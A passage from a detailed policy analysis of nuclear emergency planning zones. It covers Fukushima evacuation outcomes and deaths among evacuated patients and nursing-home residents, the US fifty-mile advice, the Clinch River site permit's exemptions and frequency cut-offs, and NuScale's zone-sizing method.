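| 12 March, 18:25 | Within 20 km | Evacuate |
| 15 March | 20–30 km | Shelter indoors |
| 25 March | 20–30 km | Leave voluntarily |
| 22 April | Areas above 2 rem a year | Leave within a month |

The government extended the evacuation to the edge of the planned zone, 10 kilometres from the plant, nine hours after its first order, and to 20 kilometres (12 miles) less than 22 hours after that first order. About 78,000 people left the 20-kilometre area. The government gave the first orders before it had any sign of a release, and the 20-kilometre order about three hours after a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1. By April, circular zones around the plant no longer matched the contamination, and the village of Iitate, 40 kilometres to the northwest, had to be evacuated too.

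This expansion worked for most people. The National Research Council cites a United Nations estimate that evacuation reduced doses in the evacuated areas by up to a factor of ten. It credits good execution, improvisation and the luck that the wind carried about 80 percent of the radioactive material out to sea.

Officials ordering the evacuation knew very little about the state of the plant. The tsunami had disabled 23 of the 24 radiation monitors on the site, and the system that should have sent plant data to the authorities had failed. The local response centre, 5 kilometres from the reactors, had no power, and the roads around it were damaged. Many evacuees, perhaps most, had to move repeatedly. The government did not tell people leaving the 20-kilometre area to take potassium iodide, which keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid, until 16 March. By then the evacuation was over and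 about half of the iodine had escaped. Four towns with tablets in stock had handed them out the day before without waiting for instructions. Officials were able to improvise a longer evacuation for people with cars but not a timely supply of tablets.

In a small American example, a 2006 chemical fire in Apex, North Carolina, forced about 17,000 people within roughly four miles to leave late at night. Scientific American notes that officials could draw on the ten-mile plan for the nearby Shearon Harris nuclear plant. This gives some support to the idea that a plan for one kind of emergency can serve as a base for responding to others, though it doesn't show how much worse the evacuation would have gone without the plan.

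### The American fifty-mile advice

On 16 March the US government advised its citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant. Three days earlier, the NRC had called its own ten-mile standard roughly equivalent to Japan's 20-kilometre evacuation distance.

The NRC (2011) explained the change in a letter from its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, to Senator Jim Webb. Its staff had run two calculations with RASCAL, a computer code for estimating doses during an accident. In the first, they assumed that the core of Unit 2 was uncovered and its containment failed completely, releasing unfiltered material for about ten hours in slow winds and light rain. The calculated dose at 50 miles was 8.1 rem. In the second, they assumed damage to about a third of the fuel in Units 2 and 3 and all the fuel in Unit 4's storage pool, with stronger winds and a 15-hour release. The calculated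 dose at 50 miles was 9.9 rem.

Fifty miles was where the staff had set the code to stop, not a distance that either calculation produced. The dose there was still eight to ten times the 1 rem guide. In the first run, the dose fell about twelvefold between 10 and 50 miles, close to what the 1.5-power rule predicts. In the second, it fell only from 14 to 9.9 rem. Taken literally, the second run would have been a reason to evacuate people well beyond 50 miles.

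The assumed releases were also far larger than the real one. The second run assumed a release of about 150 petabecquerels of caesium-137 (a petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ radioactive decays per second). The National Research Council puts the actual release at 6 to 20 petabecquerels, so the assumed release was 7 to 25 times too high. Jaczko called the calculations conservative, rough estimates and acknowledged that the staff had modelled a large, quick release, while the real one was slow and prolonged.

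The Philadelphia broadcaster 6abc (2011) reported that in April 2011 NRC officials told an independent advisory panel that they had relied on incomplete information and assumptions about the reactors. Jaczko still defended the advice in June. By then, Japan had raised its estimate of the release, confirmed serious damage to three cores and moved people from beyond 12 miles, although Unit 4's pool had turned out to be in better condition than feared. In March 2012, the Associated Press (2012) reported that an expert panel co-chaired by Dale Klein, a former NRC chairman, found the advice "puzzling" and that Klein still did not know what assumptions it was based on, though Jaczko had listed them for Webb nine months earlier. The National Research Council criticized the advice for confusing and frightening Japanese residents, whose own government had not told them to leave.

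The advice seems defensible as a precaution, since the people giving it could not find out what was happening inside the plant, but it greatly overestimated how far the danger reached. Doses exceeded some US protective action guides more than 30 kilometres (19 miles) away, so a similar accident in the United States would probably call for action outside the ten-mile zone. But this is weak evidence for planning out to 50 miles, although campaigners have used it that way. NIRS's *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors* contrasts the ten-mile zones with the roughly 120 million Americans who live within 50 miles of a plant.

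Jaczko also wrote that US emergency planning allows zones to expand as conditions require, and that the NRC would do much the same at home. Advising American citizens in Japan to leave did little to test that, because nobody had to find buses and hospital beds for everyone within 50 miles.

### Deaths among patients and nursing-home residents

The evacuation did the most harm to people who could not drive away. A review by Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, reports that 43 patients died immediately after the evacuation of three hospitals and 17 more died within three months. No plan existed for such a large release. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* lists kidney failure and hypothermia among the causes of such deaths, and attributes them to interrupted care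 rather than radiation. Some patients travelled far and were moved several times, and some institutions refused to admit evacuees for fear of contamination.

The National Research Council describes an analysis of monthly deaths among 1,770 elderly people moved from nursing homes within 20 kilometres of the plant. The analysis found 109 more deaths than expected. Pneumonia was the most common cause.

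*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) followed 715 people who had lived in five homes in Minamisoma, 328 of whom were there when the earthquake struck. The death rate rose from about 15 to 40 per 100 person-years, a 2.68-fold increase (95 percent confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). Distance travelled made no measurable difference to mortality, but death rates differed greatly between homes. Three homes evacuated without government help to places more than 300 kilometres away that were not ready for them. Residents slept on mattresses on the floor, and medical supplies stopped for three days.

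A rehabilitation home in the same city waited until it had suitable vehicles and government support, moved its 87 residents once, and kept their care going. Its death rate did not rise. Good organisation was not always enough, however. A fourth home also had proper vehicles, government support and continuous care, but its death rate almost quadrupled. Its residents already needed more intensive care, and the rehabilitation home had its own medical service. The estimate for the rehabilitation home is also imprecise because it is based on only six deaths.

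Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group of people who were not evacuated, so they could not separate the effect of moving from that of the disaster. A later study of 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities included such a group. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* summarises the study as finding that evacuees had 3.37 times the risk of death of those who were not evacuated (95 percent confidence interval 1.66 to 6.81).

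### Comparing evacuation with radiation

Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, compared the risks of evacuation and radiation in days of life lost. They studied 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes in Minamisoma, and used two homes in neighbouring Soma, which did not evacuate, to estimate the effect of the disaster itself.

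| Situation | Days of life lost, residents | Days of life lost, staff |
|---|---|---|
| Actual evacuation on 22 March | 11,000 | Not measured |
| Radiation from staying 90 more days | 1.7 | 26 |
| Radiation dose of 2 rem in the first year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Radiation dose of 10 rem in the first year | 530 | 5,300 |

Residents lost an average of about 58 days of life each because of the evacuation. If the same people had fared as residents of the Soma homes did, they would have lost only 880 days in total, so disaster stress explains little of the loss. Even a radiation dose of 10 rem, twice the top of the US guide range, would have shortened residents' lives by about a twentieth as much as the evacuation did. Younger staff would have borne most of the radiation risk, because they had more years in which to develop cancer.

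This is not a general case against evacuation, for two reasons. First, Murakami and colleagues did not estimate how many residents would have died if they had stayed for 90 days while food and drugs ran short, or during the later evacuation. Second, the three homes had the largest rises in mortality among the five that Nomura and colleagues had studied. Murakami and colleagues left out the rehabilitation home because it was a different type of facility. Their 11,000 days measure the harm from evacuating frail people badly. A better evacuation might have done much less harm, which is also their main point.

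### The official count

Japan certifies some deaths as "disaster-related". The official tally, the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 2,350 such deaths in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025, out of 3,810 nationwide. Of those 2,350 people, 2,112 were over 65. Minamisoma City's *東日本大震災に係る被害状況及び復旧状況について* (2026) reports 522 disaster-related deaths in the city, compared with 636 people killed directly by the disaster.

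Disaster-related deaths include those of people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami as well as by the nuclear evacuation. Matsumoto and colleagues explain that the term is legal rather than medical, and that a family must apply to a local committee, which decides without uniform standards. The count may therefore miss some deaths, and committees have certified others without a medical evaluation. Still, disaster-related deaths made up a larger share of all deaths in Fukushima than in the other two badly hit prefectures, possibly because contamination kept people away for so long.

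More than 30 percent of the certified deaths in Minamisoma occurred more than six months after the earthquake. Better buses and hospital transfers in the first week would have done little for many of these people. Their deaths have more to do with long displacement, which depends on how much long-lived radioactive material lands on the ground. The number of displaced people in Fukushima peaked at 164,865 and was still 22,625 in May 2026, according to Tamura City's *福島県の復興状況について* (2026).

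### Planning first, or evacuating less

Critics of small zones conclude from this that improvised evacuations kill people, so evacuations must be planned in advance. The National Research Council likewise urged US authorities to check whether their plans would work beyond ten miles and to test them in regular exercises. Written plans are not enough, however, since 54 of the 59 municipalities in Fukushima Prefecture had reported in a 2006 survey that they had evacuation strategies for elderly people.

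Supporters of small zones conclude instead that evacuation is itself dangerous and that authorities should not order it to avoid small doses. They also have good evidence. Matsumoto and colleagues write that an excessive response to the accident led to many deaths, and *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified* makes a similar point about Chernobyl and Fukushima. The same concern prompted a petition asking the NRC to require that protective actions do more good than harm.

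The two lessons are compatible if plans don't require everyone to evacuate. Someone has to decide beforehand which patients should stay, up to what dose, and who will bring them food, fuel and medicine. US guidance was already moving this way in 2013, when the Environmental Protection Agency suggested in a draft that sheltering might be better for frail people at projected doses of up to 5 rem over four days, or 10 rem when evacuation was difficult. In Matsumoto and colleagues' review, Shogo Takahara of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency estimates that two days indoors would cut the first week's dose by about 60 percent in a large release. The reduction would be about 40 percent if the release were mainly noble gases, because more of the radiation would come through the roof.

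But sheltering needs preparation too. Shimada, Nomura and colleagues (2018), in *Balancing the risk of the evacuation and sheltering-in-place options*, studied patients who stayed in a hospital 22 kilometres from the plant. They concluded that a well-planned evacuation might save more lives than staying if a hospital cannot count on enough resources.

The remaining disagreement is whether to require any of this preparation around a reactor whose designers expect only small doses. A supporter could argue that without an off-site zone, officials would be less tempted to order a needless evacuation. The Minamisoma homes count against that argument because nobody ordered them to leave. The government had told people in their area to stay indoors, but they left because they feared radiation and were short of food, petrol and medical supplies. *Demographic transition and factors associated with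 remaining in place* (Morita, Nomura and colleagues, 2018) reports that the population of the sheltering area studied fell to 12.5 percent of its earlier level. People may leave whether or not anyone has planned for it, though presumably far fewer would leave after a minor accident without an earthquake and tsunami.

### From a large plant to a small reactor

The evacuation distances at Fukushima are of little use in planning for a small reactor. Three cores melted there, and the earthquake and tsunami had left the response without power, roads and emergency workers. A single small reactor has much less radioactive material to release. But a flood could still disable more than one reactor at a site with several, and an earthquake would occupy the local fire service whatever the size of the plant.

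A smaller core does not by itself justify a zone that ends at the fence. The NRC's first RASCAL run was for a reactor of 2,350 megawatts thermal. With the same weather and the same fraction of material escaping, doses from a 250-megawatt reactor would be about 9.4 times lower. The dose would still be about 570 rem at half a mile and 10 rem at ten miles, and it would not fall below 1 rem until somewhere between 40 and 50 miles. The run used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but to bring the half-mile dose down to 1 rem, a designer would have to show that the fraction escaping would be nearly 600 times smaller.

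If a designer can show that, most of what happened around Fukushima becomes irrelevant, including the long displacement. Takahara estimates that after a controlled release through venting, the dose within 30 kilometres would be unlikely to exceed 10 rem even if nobody took shelter. That is still above the US guides, so the estimate alone would not settle the question for an American site. But moving a bedridden patient is equally dangerous near a reactor of any size. Even a county that never expects to evacuate anyone has a reason to plan with its hospitals and nursing homes how they would keep running for a few days after an alarm at the plant.

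## Clinch River: a site permit that allowed a smaller zone

In May 2016 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies electricity to about 10 million people, asked the NRC for an early site permit for small modular reactors in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. TVA had not chosen a reactor. The NRC uses early site permits to settle questions about a site, including some about emergency planning, before a company picks a design. The company needs a further permit to build anything.

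The site covers 935 acres beside the Clinch River, where the government once planned an experimental breeder reactor. According to TVA's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Early Site Permit Application*, 856 people lived within two miles of its centre and about 186,500 within fifteen miles. TVA described a hypothetical plant based on preliminary information about four reactor designs. NRC's *Early Site Permit Application (ESPA) Review* (2019) lists them, from NuScale's at 160 megawatts thermal to Westinghouse's at 800. The site's combined capacity could be up to 2,420 megawatts thermal. Because the hypothetical plant exceeded 250 megawatts per reactor, TVA could not use the old exception for small power reactors and had to ask for exemptions from the ten-mile rule. In 2015, the commissioners had told NRC staff to be ready for such requests while the agency worked on a general rule.

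TVA submitted two emergency plans and proposed to choose between them later. The plan for a two-mile zone needed only two exemptions, both from the ten-mile distance, and kept the usual off-site planning. The plan for a site-boundary zone, one that ends at the edge of the plant's own land, needed 25 exemptions, which covered state and local radiological plans, public warning, evacuation time estimates and off-site exercises. TVA expected all four designs to qualify for the two-mile zone and at least one to qualify for the site boundary. It also had a commercial reason to ask for a smaller zone. It hoped that small reactors could replace old fossil-fuel plants, and the locations of those plants made a small zone "a critical prerequisite."

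With a site-boundary zone, officials would respond to a release under Tennessee's all-hazards plan, which covers every kind of emergency. TVA would still detect any release and notify them. TVA also intended to write a second plan with the Tennessee Emergency Management Agency, which the agency would own and which would sit outside the NRC licence. The state, two counties and the city of Oak Ridge wrote letters of support, so TVA had the local backing that Seabrook's owners had lacked. The site also lies within the emergency planning zone of the Department of Energy's neighbouring nuclear reservation, so local officials would have some radiological preparation whatever the NRC decided.

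### Three criteria and two cut-offs

TVA took its criteria from the three tests of 1978 but added explicit screening frequencies for core melts.

| Accidents considered | Screening frequency, per reactor-year | Limit outside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| The worst design-basis accident | None | 1 rem over four days |
| Core melts with the containment intact | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 1 rem over four days |
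| Core melts with containment failure or bypass | 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of 200 rem in 24 hours, given a core melt |

TVA used a stricter dose limit than the 1978 task force but a more lenient weather assumption. Its limit was 1 rem, the bottom of the guide range, while the task force had accepted a ten-mile zone even though doses from some plants exceeded 1 rem at that distance. TVA calculated doses for average weather at the site, whereas the 1978 figures for design-basis accidents assumed unusually poor dispersion.

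To apply the cut-offs, an analyst starts with the chosen reactor's probabilistic risk assessment and selects every accident sequence with a frequency above 10⁻⁸. The analyst then groups sequences that damage the core at similar times with similar equipment available, and compares each group's total frequency with the cut-off. Grouping makes it harder to get an accident below a cut-off by dividing it into variants, but this could still happen if each variant were too infrequent to be selected. For example, a hundred variants of 9 × 10⁻⁹ each add up to nine times the cut-off for containment failures, but none would be included in a group.

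For containment failures, the analyst then calculates

C(r) = Σᵢ fᵢ × Pᵢ(200 rem, r) / F

Here fᵢ is the frequency of scenario i, Pᵢ is the probability that it gives someone at distance r more than 200 rem, and F is the total core damage frequency. The zone has to reach the distance at which C falls below 0.001. C resembles the conditional probability in the 1978 report, except that its numerator includes only scenarios with frequencies above 10⁻⁷, while its denominator includes every core melt. Leaving a scenario out of the numerator has the same effect as assuming that it can never give anyone more than 200 rem.

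### The NuScale example

The NRC staff asked TVA to show that the method could work, and TVA applied it to a single NuScale reactor at Clinch River. According to the staff's safety evaluation, NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, the average doses at the site boundary were well below the 1 rem limit for both the design-basis accident and core melts with the containment intact. These low doses support a small zone because they depend on how much radioactive material would escape.

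TVA had no result for core melts with containment failure or bypass, because no such scenario was frequent enough to test. The example therefore does not show that doses from these worst accidents would be low. Because they were excluded for their rarity, the example would still have supported a zone ending at the fence even if the release in one of them had been ten times larger.

After the hearing in August 2019, the commissioners asked why it was appropriate to leave out a scenario that made up 99 percent of the core damage frequency in the example. NRC staff replied that the scenario's mean frequency was below 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year and that TVA's criteria excluded accidents that improbable (NRC, 2019).

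The total core damage frequency in the example was therefore below about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a tenth of the cut-off for core melts with the containment intact, so no accident of that kind could have been frequent enough to test either. But TVA had promised to substitute a suitable release for this category if the risk assessment produced no scenario above the cut-off. The low dose for an intact containment presumably comes from such a substitute. TVA made no similar promise for containment failures, where a substitute would have mattered more.

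The required zone size can change sharply at the cut-off. Suppose one scenario accounts for 99 percent of core melts and always gives people at the fence more than 200 rem. If its estimated frequency is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, C at the fence is 0.99, almost a thousand times the limit, and the zone has to extend further. If the analyst revises the estimate to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, C falls to zero and the zone can end at the fence, even though the accident is just as dangerous and its estimated frequency has fallen by less than a fifth. Analysts can rarely estimate such low frequencies that precisely, a problem that became central in the NRC's review of NuScale's own method.

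### The case for leaving out rare accidents

A reasonable argument for having some cut-off is that, without one, the designer of a safer reactor would have to meet a stricter standard in absolute terms. In 1978 the task force put the frequency of core melts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so a conditional probability of one in a thousand corresponded to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. For a reactor with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁷, the same conditional probability corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰, which is 500 times stricter.

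The remaining risk would also be small by the standards of 1978. The task force accepted that doses beyond ten miles would reach the guides, and require people to act, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year. Any single excluded accident at Clinch River would be at least 150 times rarer, even if it always exceeded the guides. This comparison makes TVA's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because people just beyond the fence could receive far higher doses than people ten miles away, and there could be several excluded accidents whose frequencies add up.

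TVA also applied the cut-off to each reactor separately, although people living nearby would face the risk from every reactor on the site. Fifteen NuScale reactors would fit within the site's limit on thermal power. An accident with a frequency of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ at each reactor would have a frequency of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole site, well above the cut-off.

TVA listed several precedents for 10⁻⁷. The closest was NUREG-1860, an NRC feasibility study for a new regulatory framework, which would have had emergency planners consider accidents down to that frequency "but no lower." Another was an NRC guide that allows plant modifications to raise the frequency of large early releases by up to 10⁻⁷ per year, but that rule covers small changes in risk, not which accidents to plan for. TVA also cited the 1978 report, in which one graph showed conditional probabilities down to one in a thousand.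 That is weak support, because one in a thousand was just the bottom of the graph's scale, and the task force had declined to set a cut-off.

### A limit on the release

TVA wanted exemptions that would apply to more than one design, so the NRC staff needed more than the NuScale example. They pointed out in their evaluation that the example used a reactor at the low end of the power range and did not necessarily support a smaller zone for any other design.

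TVA therefore built a composite source term from three calculated releases, two from the NuScale example and one from an accident at an 800-megawatt reactor. For each radioactive isotope and each period of the accident, it used the largest of the three figures, then added up the periods and increased the totals by 25 percent. It applied its own method to the result and found that doses at the site boundary stayed within the limits. The staff made this source term a condition of the permit. To use the exemptions, TVA would have to show that the releases in its later analysis were no larger.

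The Clinch River limit allows a release of about 89 curies (0.0033 petabecquerels) of caesium-137 over four days. The Fukushima accident released roughly 1,800 to 6,100 times as much. If a designer could guarantee that no accident would exceed the limit, there would be little reason to prepare for evacuation outside the fence.

But the condition applies to the source term "used in the EPZ [emergency planning zone] sizing analysis," so an accident too rare to enter that analysis could release far more without breaching the condition. Also, none of the three releases behind the composite came from the containment-failure category, because the NuScale example had no accidents in that category and TVA had used a design-basis accident for the larger reactor.

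In their answers after the hearing, the staff explained that TVA could ask for a variance from the condition if a chosen reactor exceeded the limit, and that they would judge the request by TVA's dose criteria. They still thought the condition was necessary because, without it, the method might produce a zone of three or five miles, for which TVA had submitted neither a plan nor exemption requests.

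### The staff's reasons for accepting the method

The staff had never reviewed a method for sizing the zone at a particular power-reactor site. They compared TVA's criteria with those in the 1978 report and called them "essentially the same." The staff concluded that a zone sized this way would give people near Clinch River the same "dose savings" as the ten-mile zone gives people near a large reactor. The ten-mile distance was therefore not needed to achieve the rule's purpose, which is one ground on which the NRC may grant an exemption.

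Smaller zones also had precedents. Around 1980 the NRC had set five-mile zones for three water-cooled reactors of less than 250 megawatts thermal (Big Rock Point, La Crosse and Humboldt Bay) and for the gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain reactor. A joint committee of the NRC and FEMA had recommended these zones because the reactors contained less radioactive material and, in many accidents, would take longer to release much of it. The NRC had never exempted a large light-water reactor from the ten-mile zone. The older cases support TVA's reliance on small cores and slow accidents, but not a frequency cut-off or a zone with no off-site land.

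In the 2018 version of their evaluation, the staff found that TVA's frequency limits appeared reasonable but put off deciding which accidents to select until they had a risk assessment for a real design. They also did not find that the NuScale example justified a particular zone. Some accounts at the time went further. *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won’t Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, said the staff's audit had found that a NuScale plant would meet the conditions for a site-boundary zone. World Nuclear News' *US regulators discuss smaller SMR emergency zones* carries a clarification that the staff had accepted a method for later use but had not yet agreed to a smaller zone.

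### FEMA's objections

TVA proposed no off-site planning under the site-boundary plan, so FEMA had nothing to assess under the NRC's rules. FEMA did review the two-mile plan. It found no physical obstacle to evacuation and agreed that TVA had drawn the boundary with local needs in mind. But in August 2017 it told the NRC that it could not support a finding that two miles was adequate, and in January 2018 it repeated that it was not endorsing the distance.

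FEMA (2019) set out its wider objections in a July 2019 letter, at the NRC staff's suggestion. It would not endorse a site-boundary or two-mile zone for any small reactor until the risk assessment included threats such as insiders, cyberattacks, hostile states and electromagnetic pulses. It thought state and local authorities should be central to deciding what off-site preparation to require. It also doubted that an all-hazards plan was enough for a radiological emergency, and warned that in a worst case local responders might struggle to protect people with improvised measures.

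Michael Scott, who directed the NRC's preparedness division, responded at the hearing on 14 August 2019 that NRC rules are meant to make nuclear risk very small, not zero, and do not focus on the worst conceivable case. When asked whether FEMA had offered any technical basis for doubting the staff's conclusions, he said he knew of none. The transcript is attached to the NRC's *Order (Setting Deadline for Proposed Transcript Corrections)* (2019).

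On deliberate attacks, the staff relied on studies done after September 11, 2001. They argued that an attack might change how an accident starts, but the fuel would melt no faster and the release would be no larger than in accidents that planners already considered. This is a good answer if the calculation still includes an accident with an equally large release. In the NuScale example, however, TVA had left out every accident with containment failure or bypass because equipment failures and natural events were so unlikely to cause one. That low frequency does not apply to an attacker who sets out to cause such an accident. FEMA did not estimate how likely a successful attack was, and perhaps nobody can, but the staff's reply did not address this part of FEMA's concern.

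The two agencies also disagreed about the protective action guides (PAGs), and both cited the Environmental Protection Agency's 2017 manual. FEMA pointed out that the guides are doses at which to act, not a line between safe and unsafe conditions, and called it inappropriate to use them to decide whether a plan is needed. Scott quoted a passage in the manual that bases the zone's size on "the maximum distance at which a PAG might be exceeded." The 1992 edition had advised against requiring a zone at facilities where accident doses would stay below the guides at the site boundary. The NRC seems to have had the stronger argument, but the manual does not settle the dispute over rare accidents, because whether a guide "might be exceeded" depends on which accidents are counted.

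FEMA suspected that the NRC was counting on a massive federal response if an accident affected people outside the site boundary. Scott denied this and said a reactor that qualified for a site-boundary zone would be highly unlikely to need such a response. TVA was more confident that officials could improvise. It wrote that they could measure radiation within a few hours using remote monitors and then warn people by text message and social media. The failures of monitoring and communication at Fukushima are a reason to doubt this, at least after a natural disaster.

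### Baran's questions at the hearing

Only TVA and the NRC staff could testify at the hearing, which dealt with the uncontested part of the case. FEMA officials attended but did not speak. Most of the criticism came from one of the four commissioners, Jeff Baran.

Baran asked whether anyone would use judgment in setting the zone's size or whether a formula would decide it. Michelle Hart, the engineer who had reviewed the method, said that it determined the distance at which doses might exceed the guides, and that the staff would consider uncertainty and defence in depth when TVA applied it. Baran thought this was a significant departure from the past. He quoted a line from the 1978 report in which the task force denied basing emergency planning on quantified probabilities. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, had already quoted the same report's phrase about consequences "tempered by probability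 considerations."

Baran pressed hardest on the staff's finding that people would have the same level of protection. He asked how a zone without dedicated radiological planning could protect people equally well if such planning works better than all-hazards planning. Scott replied that there was a "different level of hazard" and compared such a reactor to the research reactors that have long operated without off-site plans. Patricia Milligan, one of his staff, pointed to FEMA's planning guide, which treats many evacuation tasks as common to all hazards. When asked again after the hearing, the staff wrote that they could not assess how effective all-hazards plans were because they did not review them.

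Scott's answer is consistent for the accidents included in the calculation. If doses outside the fence from those accidents are too low to call for action, people lose little without the plan. But in an accident the analysts excluded, people near Clinch River could need to evacuate and would be less prepared than people near a large reactor. The staff's finding of equal protection therefore depends on accepting the cut-off for excluding accidents.

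Baran also saw a danger of circular reasoning. TVA had justified the exemptions by the safety of small reactors, but nobody knew which reactor it would build, and the NRC had not approved any of the four designs. Hart answered that the staff could not verify those safety features and had based their finding on the method itself, which TVA would have to apply to a real design. That largely answers the objection, but it makes the precedent harder to confine to small reactors. When Baran asked whether anything in the logic would prevent its use at the existing large plants, Scott said no, though their owners would need exemptions too. The staff had not estimated how large the zones at those plants would be under the method.

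TVA had assumed that each accident would involve only one reactor. Baran called accidents affecting several reactors at once a basic lesson of Fukushima. NRC design rules restrict the sharing of safety equipment between reactors, and the staff said they would decide whether to include multi-reactor accidents once they had seen the chosen design. That is a sensible order for reviewing the engineering, but it meant the commissioners voted on the method with another important question still open.

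### The permit and TVA's choice of reactor

On 17 December 2019 the NRC (2019) announced that the commissioners had authorised the permit, for up to 20 years. They found the staff's review adequate, so the permit included the sizing method, both outline emergency plans and all 25 exemptions. The staff had proposed seven permit conditions, two of them on emergency planning, and a list of matters for TVA to address in its next application. TVA still had to apply the method to a specific reactor and show that the result supported one of the two zones. If a reactor qualified for neither, TVA would need a new emergency plan. Utility Dive reported that TVA had no plans to build at the time.

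TVA later chose the BWRX-300, a boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi that was not among the four designs in the original application. In July 2025 the NRC published a notice of TVA's application to build one, and its staff have since reviewed the site again for that reactor in NRC's *Site Characteristics and Site Parameters*. The BWRX-300 produces about 870 megawatts of heat, more than the 800 per reactor assumed in the 2019 permit and more than five times as much as the NuScale reactor in the example, so the low doses in that example are weak evidence of what doses a BWRX-300 accident would cause. To use the 2019 exemptions, TVA would have to redo the calculation for BWRX-300 accidents and either show that the reactor's releases fit within the permit's limit or obtain a variance.

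## NuScale's method for a zone that ends at the site boundary

TVA tested its approach at Clinch River on a NuScale reactor, but NuScale was also seeking approval for its own method, which any buyer of its reactors could use. In December 2015 it submitted the method to the NRC as topical report TR-0915-17772. A topical report lets the NRC review a question once so that later applicants can cite the answer. NuScale's reactor fell under the old exception for power reactors of less than 250 megawatts thermal. The NRC had set no test for that exception, so NuScale had to propose one, including a frequency cut-off. The NRC approved the method after almost seven years and three revisions.

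### The reactor and its core damage frequency

A NuScale plant consists of small reactors called modules. NuScale's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2022) describes each module as having its core, steam generators and pressuriser inside a single vessel. A containment vessel surrounds that vessel, and the module sits partly submerged in a pool below ground level. Up to twelve modules share one pool. In the 2015 design, each module produced 160 megawatts of heat and 50 megawatts of electricity.

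Heat passes from the core to the pool by natural circulation, convection and conduction. The safety systems therefore need no electric power and no action by operators for at least 72 hours after a design-basis accident. NuScale calculates that if all twelve modules shut down and nobody cooled the pool, the water would take several months to boil down to the wall that separates off the spent fuel, and longer to expose the fuel. The containment may leak no more than 0.2 percent of its volume a day, according to NuScale (2019).

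NuScale's published core damage frequency for this design is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year for one module, or one accident in roughly three billion years. A plant with twelve modules would have a frequency of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Both figures cover only "internal events" at full power, which are mainly equipment failures and operator errors. They exclude fires, floods, storms, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown. The omission of earthquakes is especially important because the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, wrote in its *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022) that earthquakes were likely to dominate NuScale's risk.

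### Choosing the accidents

An applicant using the approved method starts with a probabilistic risk assessment that covers every hazard and operating mode, and lists all the accident sequences in it. Each sequence consists of an initiating event and the success or failure of each safety system that should respond. NuScale defines sequences by whole systems, regardless of which valve or pump caused a system to fail. This limits how finely an analyst can divide one accident into rarer variants.

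For every hazard except earthquakes, the applicant then sorts the sequences by estimated frequency per module-year:

- At 10⁻⁷ or above, the sequence goes into the calculation.
- Between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the applicant works out the uncertainty in the estimate and includes the sequence if the 95th percentile reaches 10⁻⁷.
- At 10⁻⁸ or below, the applicant drops the sequence.

Analysts often describe uncertainty in these frequencies with a lognormal distribution, whose 95th percentile is at most about 3.9 times its mean. With such a distribution, a sequence with a mean below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ fails the middle step's check however uncertain the estimate is, so the check lowers the effective cut-off by a factor of four at most.

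NuScale's published frequency for all internal events combined is less than one-thirtieth of the level below which an applicant may drop a single sequence. Based on that figure, no internal accident at full power would enter the calculation or even need the uncertainty check.

NuScale compares each accident sequence with the cut-off separately, whereas TVA compared groups of sequences. An applicant using NuScale's method could therefore drop many similar sequences even if their combined frequency exceeded the cut-off. But NuScale uses a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ even for accidents in which the containment holds, which is stricter than the 10⁻⁶ TVA used for them.

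NuScale gives two main reasons for choosing a cut-off of 10⁻⁷. First, the cut-off matches the range of frequencies in the Reactor Safety Study, on which the ten-mile zone was based. NuScale's version is somewhat stricter because it counts core damage whether or not much escapes, whereas the study's frequencies were for releases. Second, NuScale compares the cut-off with the NRC's goal that large releases should happen less than once in a million years. This argument is weaker because the goal applies to all accidents together and the cut-off applies to each one separately. The NRC staff said in *NRR/NSIR Observations on NuScale's Proposed RAI Responses* (2021) that they expected the total for the whole site, including earthquakes, to meet the goal.

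Next, the applicant checks whether any remaining sequence could damage several modules. For example, loss of off-site power would affect all of them, and one defect could stop the same type of valve from opening in each. The applicant may ignore unrelated random failures that happen to occur in two modules at once. The applicant includes any other accident involving several modules if its frequency is at least 10⁻⁷ per module-year, and counts a release from each damaged module.

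Because the method applies the cut-off to single-module sequences first, the applicant does not have to assess whether a sequence that falls below it could spread to other modules. An accident in twelve modules could release about twelve times as much radioactive material as the same accident in one.

This sorting doesn't cover some risks, such as a release from the spent fuel pool or a module dropped during refuelling. The applicant must show that each meets the dose tests or is no worse than an accident already in the calculation. The applicant may leave out the pool if it meets a separate set of conditions, including that its water would take more than ten hours to boil away. The applicant may also leave out deliberate attacks if the plant meets the NRC's security rules, which include designing for the impact of a large airliner. FEMA's objection at Clinch River, that sizing should take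 account of attackers, therefore applies here too.

### From release to dose

The applicant divides the remaining accidents by whether the containment holds. If no accidents with an intact containment remain, the applicant substitutes a standard design-basis release. For this release, the applicant assumes that radioactive material leaks from the containment at its design rate directly into the open air, and that neither the pool nor the building reduces it. If no accidents with a failed or bypassed containment remain, the applicant substitutes nothing, as in TVA's example.

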